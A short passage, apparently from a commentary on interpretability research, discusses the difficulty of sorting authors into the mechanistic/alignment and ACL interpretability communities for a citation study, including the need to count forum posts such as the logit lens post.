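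Sorting the authors would be the hardest part of the study. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify a paper by whether its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic or AI alignment community or have close ties to ACL's interpretability community. That rule works fairly well for 2021, but it is harder to apply to a recent doctoral student who learned from Nanda's guides and publishes at BlackboxNLP. The study would also have to include forum posts, which citation databases generally leave out. Otherwise, an academic's citation of the logit lens post would not count as a citation of the newer group.
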